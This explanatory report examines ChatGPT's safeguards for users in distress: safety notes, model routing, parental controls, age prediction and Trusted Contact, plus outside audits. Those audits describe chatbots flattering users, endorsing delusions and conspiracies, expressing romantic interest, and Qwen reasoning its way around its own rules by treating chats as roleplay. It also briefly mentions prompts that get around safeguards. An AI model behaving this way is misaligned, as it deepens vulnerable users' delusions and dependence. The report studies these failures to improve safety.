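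Users also have less control over this context than over ordinary memories. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how to review, correct and delete what the chatbot remembers for personalisation, but describes no equivalent for safety notes. ChatGPT could therefore keep a mistaken flag on someone for an unknown period without their knowledge. People who learn of the system may also stop telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, and some may have nobody else to tell.

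OpenAI replies that the notes are separate from personalisation, narrow in scope and temporary, and that ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In August 2025, OpenAI cited the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police.

A good argument against offering an off switch is that a user who is planning suicide may be the one most likely to use it. That argument doesn't justify withholding the retention period or the error rates, and it is weaker against letting users correct a note. But reading a written record of a crisis could itself harm a user, and a user in danger might try to have an accurate note removed.

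## Routing sensitive conversations to reasoning models

ChatGPT can switch models when it detects distress. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen a different one. A month later it began sending most of these conversations to a retrained fast model instead.

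ChatGPT already had a router, a component that decides which model answers each message. OpenAI had introduced it with GPT-5 in August to send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model. Under the new measure, the router would also send sensitive conversations to a reasoning model.

### One message through the router

Suppose the woman who feels her family would be better off without her has chosen GPT-4o and spent the evening asking it about work. Late at night she mentions her family. Under the September plan, four things should happen:

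1. OpenAI's system checks the conversation and detects signs of acute distress.
2. The router bypasses GPT-4o and picks a reasoning model, such as GPT-5 Thinking.
3. The reasoning model works through the context and then writes a reply, which takes longer than usual.
4. If she next asks for help with a spreadsheet, the router chooses again, and GPT-4o can answer.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI had started testing the system. He said it switched models one message at a time and only temporarily, so it did not move the whole chat, as the announcement's reference to routing "conversations" might suggest.

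This limits the disruption, but the detector has to catch each sensitive message separately. If it caught 80% of them, with its misses falling at random, and the woman wrote ten, it would have only about an 11% chance of catching them all, so GPT-4o would probably answer at least one. Its reply might be better than usual, because models tend to stay consistent with earlier replies in a chat, and some of those would be careful. The same tendency makes it harder for a reasoning model to respond well if it takes over after GPT-4o has spent forty messages encouraging the man with the number plates.

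Turley also described a broader trigger than the announcement had. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that "acute distress" had become "sensitive and emotional topics", and heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch. The broader wording could cover a widow describing her husband's funeral, even though she may be in no danger.

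Turley said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but he did not mention an automatic notice. The Decoder had reported that users could also see which model had written a reply by hovering over the "Regenerate" button. Some users identified a stricter model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", but Turley referred only to "a reasoning model or GPT-5".

Someone in crisis is unlikely to check any of this. A notice that a safety system has been triggered could feel like a rejection to someone who has just confided in the chatbot. But without a notice, users may not understand why the replies have changed.

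### OpenAI's case for reasoning models

OpenAI said it took this measure because its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently than its other models and better resist adversarial prompts, which are messages written to get around a model's safeguards. It credited deliberative alignment, which trains the reasoning models to consult written rules before answering. When the man who hasn't slept for two nights says he will drive across the country, a fast model may match his excitement. A reasoning model can first consider his lack of sleep, which the rules treat as a possible sign of mania, and plan a calmer reply.

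The announcement linked to OpenAI's own testing but gave no figures. In November, the system card for GPT-5.1 provided a more direct comparison, from OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations (higher scores are better):

| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.466 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.812 | 0.986 |
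| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 0.893 | 0.959 | 0.893 |
| Self-harm, user seeks instructions | 0.858 | 0.979 | 0.943 |

GPT-5 Thinking beat the August version of Instant on all four tests, so OpenAI had reason to route sensitive conversations to it in September. It also scored 0.974 on a test of resistance to known adversarial prompts, compared with 0.683 for the August Instant. Most people in distress aren't trying to trick a chatbot, although some may present a dangerous question as research for a story.

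GPT-5 Thinking still failed more than half of the mental health test. If ChatGPT had switched the man with the number plates to this model during one of these difficult conversations, the reply would have been about as likely to break OpenAI's policies as to follow them. The two models also differ in ways other than reasoning, so the scores don't show how much reasoning contributed to GPT-5 Thinking's advantage.

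The October scores suggest that retraining mattered more than switching to a reasoning model. On the mental health test, the August version of GPT-5 Instant failed in 75 of every 100 replies, and GPT-5 Thinking failed in 53. After retraining, Instant failed in 6.

### The change of October 2025 and later

OpenAI changed the router on 3 October, the day it began releasing the retrained model. It wrote in its release notes that GPT-5 Instant now did "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" on these questions and could help people more quickly. ChatGPT would now send sensitive messages to Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or "Auto", which lets ChatGPT choose. The new rule didn't mention users who had selected a reasoning model, so they presumably stayed with it.

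The scores support the change for delusions, mania and emotional reliance, but less clearly for suicide. When users expressed an intent to harm themselves, the October version of Instant failed in 10.7% of replies, compared with 4.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI could have sent suicidal users to the reasoning model and users with delusions to Instant, but its published rule does not distinguish between them.

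The self-harm scores are not very stable, though. OpenAI's October addendum shows Instant's score for expressed intent rising from 0.874 in August to 0.933 in October, but the November card shows the same score for both months. Speed also has some value, because someone who has just written that they want to die may not wait long for an answer.

From November 2025, users could get some reasoning without changing models, because GPT-5.1 Instant automatically used reasoning for some requests. "Auto" still selected between models. In the system card for GPT-5.1 Instant, OpenAI said it could route conversations to "specific safer models" if measurements after launch showed a need.

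On 13 February 2026 OpenAI removed three models from ChatGPT: GPT-4o, whose users had complained about the router, GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking. They included the model to which the October rule had sent sensitive conversations. Release notes up to 18 August 2026 name no replacement and record no other change to safety routing, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models when it detects distress or now relies on each model's own training.

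### Testing the value of reasoning

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed chat histories from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, had current models write the next reply, and used an LLM judge to count harmful behaviours. It included GPT-5.4 both without reasoning and with high reasoning effort. Because the model is otherwise the same, this comparison directly tests OpenAI's rationale.

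With high reasoning, the rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, was an estimated 2.6 percentage points lower (95% interval for the difference -5.5 to 0.4). The rate of relationship behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest in the user, was an estimated 2.3 points lower (-4.3 to 0.0). Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the researchers found no clear effect on sycophancy or the harm-related behaviours.

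Reasoning may still be useful. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in only 15.6% of its replies without reasoning, so a fall of 2.6 points would be a reduction of about a sixth. The interval includes both a reduction of about a third and a slight increase. Reasoning might also help a weaker model more, since it would have more mistakes to correct.

The researchers also compared low and high reasoning effort in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and again found small, mixed differences. That comparison is weaker because the model generated roughly 13 million tokens (short pieces of text) at each setting, so it may have reasoned nearly as much on "low" as on "high".

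Qwen's written reasoning is more revealing because it contains justifications for harmful replies. The model often treated a conversation as creative writing, metaphor or roleplay and concluded that its reply complied with safety policies. In one case it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative, I am 'alive'" through the user's love, a distinction that a user who believes the chatbot loves her would hardly notice.

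A model that reasons about its rules can therefore find reasons not to follow them. Moore and colleagues only inspected examples, and OpenAI's models may have learned to apply their rules more strictly. But the examples show why reasoning before giving an answer doesn't guarantee the right one. If the model misreads the situation at the start, more reasoning may only produce a better argument for the wrong answer.

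### Why the router could still have helped

The small effect of reasoning in GPT-5.4 doesn't settle whether people who had chosen GPT-4o were better off when the router moved them to a newer model. That switch also changed the training behind the replies, including how the developer had taught the model to handle flattery and distress. DelusionEval's results for GPT-4o suggest how much this can matter:

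| Share of replies showing the behaviour | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4, no reasoning | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional behaviour, all kinds | 50.3% | 15.6% | 13.0% |
| Endorsing a delusion | 36.7% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Relationship behaviour, all kinds | 36.0% | 11.1% | 8.8% |
| Expressing romantic interest | 50.0% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| Discouraging self-harm (higher is better) | 30.0% | 70.0% | 71.1% |

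Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 without reasoning lowered delusional behaviour by 34.7 points, about 13 times the reduction from adding high reasoning. The method also resembles routing mid-conversation, because the new model has to continue a chat that another model has already taken in the wrong direction. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies.

But ChatGPT's router never switched users from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, because OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, three weeks after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In autumn 2025 the router sent people to versions of GPT-5 that Moore and colleagues did not test. So the results make it plausible that routing helped GPT-4o's users, mainly because the newer models had better training, but they don't measure the benefit.

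OpenAI could measure the effect of routing but has published no separate figure for it. Its October report on sensitive conversations listed re-routing to "safer models" among the company's improvements but did not separate its effect from that of the retraining. A controlled test would have to withhold the switch from some people in distress, which would be hard to justify if OpenAI believed the switch protected them. OpenAI could more safely assign sensitive messages at random to two of the newer models and compare the replies.

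### Objections from users who were switched

Many ChatGPT subscribers objected that OpenAI was overriding a choice of model they had paid for. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who argued that adults should pick the model that suits their work and risk tolerance. The subscriber complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers and a model picker that's now basically UI theater".

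*GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, describes replies marked "GPT‑5 used" in the middle of chats where the writer had selected GPT-4o. The writer noticed the change in emotional conversations and in creative work, such as symbolic writing, and said it altered the tone and depth of the replies. The post doesn't establish whether the safety router caused every switch, but a distress detector might misjudge fiction and poetry about pain.

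The Decoder reports that users had suspected OpenAI of saving money by using the general router to send expensive requests to cheaper models. That motive doesn't fit the safety router as OpenAI first described it, since a reasoning model generates more text and would normally cost more to run. Saving money is harder to rule out as a motive for the October rule, although OpenAI gave speed as its reason and could cite better test scores on mental health.

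Turley replied that the system was similar to the existing practice of sending hard questions to reasoning models, and was meant to handle sensitive topics "with extra care". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* quotes him as adding that OpenAI wanted to "learn from real-world use before a wider rollout".

Turley's reply partly answers the charge of secrecy, because ChatGPT would name the model when asked, but it doesn't answer the objection about choice. People who ask for a reasoning model want more help with a problem, whereas many of the people the safety router moved had deliberately picked GPT-4o, and his reply offered them no way to opt out.

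OpenAI has a good argument against letting users turn the router off. Someone whose delusion GPT-4o keeps affirming may be especially keen to stay with it, and would probably be among the first to opt out. The argument is strongest for acute distress and weakens as the trigger expands to emotional topics in general, because the router then overrides the model choice of more people who are grieving, writing fiction or having a bad day. OpenAI hasn't published how many messages it re-routed or how often it did so by mistake.

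### Why outsiders can't test the router at scale

Researchers usually test chatbots through an API, which lets a program send thousands of messages to a model automatically. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an audit led from Princeton University, found no indication that OpenAI's safety router operates when someone uses GPT-4o this way. The researchers conclude that there is no way to run automated tests of the router at scale. Outsiders have to type or paste messages into ChatGPT by hand, as the audit's research assistants did.

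Testers can't easily tell which model wrote a reply. They can ask ChatGPT which model is active, but that question is a new message, which the router might send to a different model than the previous one. OpenAI hasn't explained which of the two ChatGPT would name. Asking also interrupts the conversation they are studying.

Because of routing, tests of GPT-4o in the app after September 2025 may include replies from GPT-5, while tests through the API measure GPT-4o alone. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred simulated users to outside help about 40 times as often in the app as through the API. Routing could explain part of that difference, but so could the app's standing instructions or its other safety filters, and outsiders can't separate their effects.

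## Parental controls, age prediction and alerts to trusted people

OpenAI has added measures to ChatGPT that restrict a user's account or tell someone close to the user that something may be wrong. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, age prediction in January 2026, and alerts to a contact chosen by an adult user in May 2026. The company has explained in some detail how these measures work but has published no figures on how many people use them or how often they fail.

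### Linking a parent's account

OpenAI launched parental controls about five weeks after the Raine family sued it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link accounts, and the controls start only when that person accepts. OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* adds that a teenager can link with only one parent or guardian at a time. Either side can end the link, but the parent receives a notice if the teenager does so.

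While the accounts are linked, the parent manages settings that the teenager can't change. These are the main ones:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On | Reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay |
| Saved memories | On | Lets ChatGPT use what it remembers about the teenager |
| Voice mode | On | Allows spoken conversations |
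| Image generation | On | Allows the teenager to create and edit images |
| Study Mode | Off | Starts new chats with guided learning |
| Quiet hours | Off | Blocks ChatGPT during one chosen period |

Parents can't read their teen's ChatGPT conversations, but they can stop OpenAI from using them to improve its models. They should check this setting themselves, because sources disagree about the default. OpenAI lists such use as off by default, while Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* (September 2026) lists it as on.

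The memory setting matters most for emotional reliance. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that memory is one of ChatGPT's "most attachment-driving design features", because a chatbot that remembers less about a user is less likely to form a relationship with them. Memory will usually stay on if a parent links accounts and changes nothing. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* also showed that a teenager with a linked account could make ChatGPT's style warmer and more enthusiastic. Nobody has published a test of whether that setting makes the chatbot more sycophantic towards teenagers. The Oxford experiment on warmth gives some reason to check, because models became less accurate even when researchers only instructed them to be warm.

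Parental controls work only if a parent and teenager link their accounts. Many families may never do this, since the parent has to know that the controls exist and the teenager has to agree. According to notes by Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU initiative on children's online safety, OpenAI reported "good engagement from families" at a session in April 2026, but the notes give no numbers.

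Teenagers can also get around the controls easily. According to Consumer Reports, they can open a second account with another email address, use ChatGPT without logging in, or word requests in ways that bypass its restrictions. The first two methods don't change the linked account, so the parent would have no reason to suspect anything. No one has published how often teenagers do this.

### Alerts to parents

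Linking accounts also turns on safety alerts, unless the parent opts out. OpenAI's systems flag messages that suggest a serious risk of self-harm, and a small team of reviewers, whom the company describes as specially trained, examines each case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification. The alert describes the general concern and includes links to support, but no transcript. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that full-time employees review everything the system flags and aim to notify parents within an hour of the message.

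OpenAI has since begun alerting parents if it bans a linked account over conversations about violence, and in August 2026 it announced further alerts about eating disorders.

Human review makes sense because most automatic flags for a rare danger will be wrong. A reviewer can see, for example, that a "suicide note" is part of a school play. But review also means that OpenAI's staff read some of a teenager's most private messages. The company has not published how many flags reviewers reject, how many alerts turn out to be mistaken, or how long reviews take in practice.

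OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes alarm parents needlessly, but thinks this is better than saying nothing when a teenager may be in danger. For example, if staying silent about a real danger does nine times as much harm as a needless alert, alerting does less harm on average whenever the chance of real danger is above 10%. This reasoning holds only if the parent is likely to help.

An outside test suggests that missed alerts are the more common failure. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on 7 October 2026, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, none of which received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity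 of what a teenager writes.

The sample is small, but chance is a poor explanation for the lack of alerts. If each account had even a one-in-five chance of setting off an alert, 13 accounts would produce none only about 5% of the time. The reason is less certain. OpenAI's system may need repeated warning signs before it flags anyone, or the reviewers may have recognised some conversations as tests and withheld the alerts. If the system does need repeated signs, a teenager who opens an account during a crisis would not set off an alert, and parents who had linked their accounts to his might assume he was safe.

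The institute is part of Common Sense Media, which had advised OpenAI on the parental controls and initially called them "a good starting point". It takes funding from industry, including some companies whose products it assesses, and says it keeps full editorial control. An earlier test by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, used a simulated teenager's account and likewise found that some safeguards worked, while others took effect late or let risky content through.

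### When the parent is the danger

Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells ChatGPT that she wants to die because her father hits her, and his account is the one linked to hers. If the system works as designed, a reviewer agrees that she is in acute distress, and within an hour her father learns that she has been discussing self-harm. He may then guess what else she has told the chatbot.

Leaving out the transcript does little to protect her, because the alert itself gives him a reason to question her. It would somewhat better protect a boy who is afraid of his parents learning that he is gay, since OpenAI wouldn't tell them why he was distressed. But worried parents are likely to ask why, and some will demand his phone.

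The girl has few ways to avoid this. She can unlink the accounts, but her father will receive a notice. She could link with her mother instead if her mother is safe and willing, but she can't name an aunt or a school counsellor, because only adults can choose their own contact. OpenAI has not published any rule that lets reviewers withhold an alert when the conversation points to the parent as the cause. When it announced the controls, it said it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, such as when there is an imminent threat to life and it can't reach a parent. The Cyberbullying Research Center describes the resulting policy in similar terms, which don't cover a father who can be reached but is himself the threat.

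OpenAI could reduce this risk by having reviewers look for signs of abuse before they send an alert, and by letting teenagers choose a second adult in advance. Some teenagers might falsely accuse a parent to prevent an alert, but the reviewer could still contact the second adult. Teenagers who fear an alert may also start using ChatGPT without logging in, where none of these protections apply. OpenAI hasn't published evidence on how teenagers or parents have reacted to alerts, so it isn't known how often alerts lead to help, punishment or silence.

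### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

Many teenagers give a false date of birth, so OpenAI also tries to work out who is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses the account's age, the times of day when its owner is active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. A more recent help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. A model might classify an account as a teenager's if its owner asks about algebra every weekday at five o'clock, although a maths tutor could produce the same pattern.

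If the system estimates that a user is under 18, or can't determine their age, OpenAI applies its settings for teenagers. Adults can have these settings removed by proving their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government identity document or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes the selfie and document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

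OpenAI acknowledges that its age-prediction system is "not perfect" but has published no error rate. The Decoder, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the system classified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases and that about 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week. If that rate held for all of them, ChatGPT would treat about 12 million minors as adults. The leaked 12% figure may come from an early version or an internal test set, so the true number could be quite different.

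The error rate mattered because OpenAI planned to use age prediction to keep children out of "Adult Mode", which would allow erotic conversations. OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, and the company later postponed it indefinitely. Keegan reports in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* that people inside the company had also warned of unhealthy emotional dependence.

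As with detecting distress, identifying more minors means mistaking more adults for minors. Suppose 100 million minors and 900 million adults use ChatGPT, and the system recognises 88% of the minors. If it also mistakes 5% of the adults for minors (an invented figure, because OpenAI hasn't published the real rate), the teenage version will have 88 million minors and 45 million adults, so about a third of its users will be adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults whom the system had placed in the teenage version, some of whom objected to proving their age on privacy grounds.

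The Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether ChatGPT mistakes teenagers for adults. Its testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days, but ChatGPT moved none of the accounts to the teenage version, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and it acknowledged this. The testers were presumably adults using ChatGPT during working hours, so other signals may have suggested that they were adults. That is a weak excuse for ignoring a user's stated age, and real teenagers often mention their age when they talk about school.

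Age prediction also doesn't alert anyone by itself. A 14-year-old whom it identifies correctly gets the teenage settings, but OpenAI has nobody to notify unless a parent is linked. If the system wrongly classifies a linked teenager as an adult, OpenAI removes the parental controls and stops the alerts. It informs both the parent and the teenager, but according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teenager can correct the mistake, by verifying his age. He may not want to if that would bring back restrictions such as quiet hours.

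### Trusted Contact

Adults have no linked parent, so OpenAI lets them choose who should hear about a crisis. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the feature works as follows:

1. The user opens ChatGPT's settings and names one adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has one week to accept. If they decline, the user can choose someone else.
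3. If OpenAI's automated system later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case. OpenAI says it tries to complete this review in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short notice by email, text message or in the app. It explains that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to expert guidance. It contains no chat details or transcript.

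The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

This design avoids much of the danger of alerting parents, because users choose someone they trust and OpenAI warns them that it may contact that person before it does so. The warning may itself help if it prompts a user to call a friend. It could also frighten a user into denying everything or closing the app, and OpenAI has published no data on which reaction is more common.

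Although one hour is a quick review for a company handling private messages, someone in immediate danger may need help sooner. OpenAI describes the feature as an addition to crisis lines and emergency services, and ChatGPT should still refer people to them. The contact may also struggle to judge the urgency from such a brief notice, or be asleep when it arrives.

The feature is opt-in, so its reach depends heavily on how many people sign up. In a hypothetical group of a million users, 1,500 are at risk, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, but only 5% of those 1,500 have named a contact who accepted. If the system detects 90% of those 75 people and reviewers approve 80% of the flagged cases, 54 contacts would receive a notice. Perfect detection would raise that to 60, while doubling sign-ups would raise it to 108.

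### NPR's test and the experts' views

NPR's reporters had trouble finding Trusted Contact when they tested it in September 2026. One of them already used ChatGPT but had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked. NPR producer Megan Lim then opened a new account on her phone. She could choose a voice during sign-up but saw no mention of the feature.

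Lim asked ChatGPT aloud whether it had a Trusted Contact feature for people with mental health problems. It said it wasn't aware of one and suggested she might be thinking of another app. It confirmed that the feature existed and explained how to turn it on only after the reporter insisted. OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that Trusted Contact didn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts and serious distress. She described adoption as "good" but gave no numbers.

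The test used one new account and a voice conversation, so ChatGPT might have answered a typed question correctly. But people in crisis also talk to ChatGPT aloud, and voice users can't know that the safeguard they set up won't work there. The missing prompt at sign-up is a more serious problem because it affects every new user. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency.

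Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention charity Now Matters Now, tried Trusted Contact and found the steps simple, though she thought they might be harder for someone very upset to follow. Earlier in 2026, she and her colleagues had held focus groups with people from their peer support programmes who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. The participants wanted a feature like this, which they could set up while thinking clearly. But they already knew the value of contact with other people, so they were among those most likely to use such a feature.

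Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that alerts to trusted people would reach those who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. She said people seriously considering suicide often feel they are a burden and believe others would be better off without them. A ChatGPT user who feels this way would have to name someone to be alerted when they are least able to believe that anyone would want to be. A therapist might spend an hour helping a patient decide whom to choose and what to tell them, and Lockman did not think a chatbot could replace that process.

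Lockman nonetheless saw the feature as another chance to connect people with human support, which research suggests protects against suicide. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, similarly argues in OpenAI's announcement that choosing someone in advance makes it easier to seek help while preserving the user's autonomy. The research is good evidence that human support helps, but it doesn't show that an automated notice leads to that support. Lockman wants research on the feature's effects before she believes that it saves lives, and OpenAI has published none.

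### Limits for minors and break reminders

Developers can also restrict what young people do with a chatbot. In August 2026 OpenAI combined its teenage settings into a single version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with users under 18, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers can still talk to it about anything personal for as long as they like, unless a parent has set quiet hours.

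Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional characters, chose a much stricter limit. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and offer them tools for making videos and stories instead. Until then it would cap their daily chat time, initially at two hours. The ban removes the conversations in which teenagers could grow attached to a character, but a lonely teenager abruptly loses a companion and may switch to another app. The ban also depends on estimating users' ages correctly.

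Meta initially left more to parents. In the same month, it announced controls that would let them turn off their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters, block particular characters and see the general topics discussed. Its main assistant would stay available. The company was under pressure because an internal document had permitted its chatbots to have sexual conversations with children, a rule it says it has changed. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that in August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving chatbots.

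Break reminders are the mildest of these measures, and users can ignore them. ChatGPT may suggest that adults take a break after extended use. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* reports that the teenage version also has break reminders, which can interrupt long sessions, and that it occasionally reminds users they are talking to AI.

OpenAI has published no study of whether people take the breaks that ChatGPT suggests. A useful study would show the reminders to a random half of heavy users, then compare how long both groups chatted over the following weeks and how much time they spent with other people. Measuring only whether users closed the app would be misleading, because someone might return ten minutes later. Reminders based on session length also seem poorly suited to people who chat often but briefly. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for twenty minutes at a time,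 fifteen times a day, might never see one.

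## What outside researchers find when they test the chatbots

Outside researchers can talk to a chatbot and grade its replies, but they can't inspect its training or switch its safeguards on and off. Several teams have graded chatbots' replies to delusional users, some simulated and some real. They agree that OpenAI's newer models reinforce delusions far less than GPT-4o did. Progress at other companies is less even, and long conversations can still make one of the better models less safe.

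### GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app

Spiral-Bench, which the AI researcher Sam Paech published in the summer of 2025, tests how a chatbot treats an impressionable user. Another language model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, and GPT-5 grades the chatbot's replies. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 and o3 scored more than 86 points at launch, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

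Paech's test uses an API, but most people use an app. Kirgis and colleagues, who include Paech, tried 14 of the test's opening messages on GPT-4o and GPT-5, each both in the ChatGPT app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Five of the openings suggest mania or psychosis. In one, a user who has slept for two hours says that lifts keep stopping at the floor he is thinking of, and asks for three hard tasks to finish within the hour. Another five openings concern conspiracies.

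Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours and four protective ones, rating each instance from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong). A reply with one mild compliment and one strong endorsement of a delusion would score 4 for harmful behaviour. The table gives average scores per reply:

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, app | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviour | 7.40 | 2.26 | 12.70 | 1.95 |
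| Delusion reinforcement | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Escalating the story or emotions | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| All protective behaviour | 2.39 | 3.22 | 0.29 | 5.05 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.50 |
| Pushback | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

In the app, GPT-4o scored more than three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour, such as encouraging the user. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 14 conversations per model. GPT-5 scored only slightly higher for protective behaviour, such as contradicting the user, and this difference could easily be due to chance.

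The audit describes GPT-5 as still averaging nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. That slightly overstates the result, because the score of 0.78 combines how often the behaviour occurred with how strong it was. In every four replies, it could mean about three mild compliments or a single very strong one. The two assistants' scores for sycophancy also agreed poorly, with a correlation of only 0.21 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.68 for referrals to help. GPT-5 was still sycophantic, but the audit can't establish how often.

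GPT-4o's results also differed by topic. In the app, it showed more protective than harmful behaviour in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, but more harmful than protective behaviour in all five about conspiracies. In one of these, it told a user suspicious of vaccines "You're not imagining a conspiracy" and offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo, followed by a fake official denial. Its safeguards may have responded to obvious signs of illness but missed a delusion that sounded like research.

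### The gap between the app and the API

GPT-4o scored 12.70 for harmful behaviour through the API and 7.40 in the app. Testing only through the API would have overstated the improvement in GPT-5, which scored about 85% lower than GPT-4o there but about 69% lower in the app, where people talk to ChatGPT.

GPT-4o may have scored better in the app partly because the safety router sent some of the messages to GPT-5. GPT-5's results differed much less between the two interfaces, with harmful behaviour slightly more common in the app.

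The protection GPT-4o's users had in the app seems to have faded as conversations went on. In the early turns, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated much less in the app than through the API, but after turn 15 it did both about equally in the two. One assistant noted that GPT-4o recommended professional help at first, then around turn 7 "switched and started to escalate rapidly". If a router had reliably caught signs of distress, the gap should have widened as the simulated user got worse.

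Referrals to help followed a similar pattern. GPT-4o and GPT-5 made about the same number in the app, but GPT-4o's peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's became more common towards the end. GPT-5's timing is better for someone whose delusion grows during the conversation.

### The reversal between August and October 2025

Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October with Spiral-Bench results from mid-August on the same 14 openings. GPT-5 graded both sets. In August, the version of GPT-5 that ran ChatGPT scored about ten times as high for harmful behaviour as for protective behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, to roughly ten to one for protective behaviour. The human graders, who scored only the October conversations, found a smaller ratio of 2.6 to one.

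GPT-4o's scores hardly changed between the two dates, so the reversal probably came from a change in GPT-5 itself, not in the grader or the simulated user. OpenAI's retraining with clinicians is the likely cause. The company began releasing the retrained model on 3 October, and the API name that the researchers used points to whichever version of GPT-5 is in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's own scores also moved in the same direction.

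The timing doesn't prove that the update caused the reversal. The audit never mentions the update and dates the tests only to "early October", so some conversations may predate the new model. OpenAI could also have made unannounced changes after August. If the update was responsible, the reversal is valuable outside evidence that retraining worked, because there is no sign that the API uses the router that complicates tests in the app.

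GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4o may therefore come more from changes made after its launch than from the model as first released. The high score that The Decoder reported in August doesn't contradict this, because it probably belongs to the separate version of GPT-5 that OpenAI offers developers, not the one in ChatGPT.

### Real conversations replayed to newer models

A simulated user may behave very differently from a person who has spent weeks in a delusion. DelusionEval avoids this problem by replaying the chat logs of 18 real users. Moore and colleagues selected 589 conversation histories, usually about 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had clearly shown at least one of 16 behaviours linked to delusions. GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the original replies.

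An LLM judge, GPT-5.1, scores each of the tested model's replies. Before the next message, the researchers replace that reply with what the original chatbot wrote. A model that would have calmed the man with the number plates at the start gets no credit for that later, because the transcript shows it encouraging him instead.

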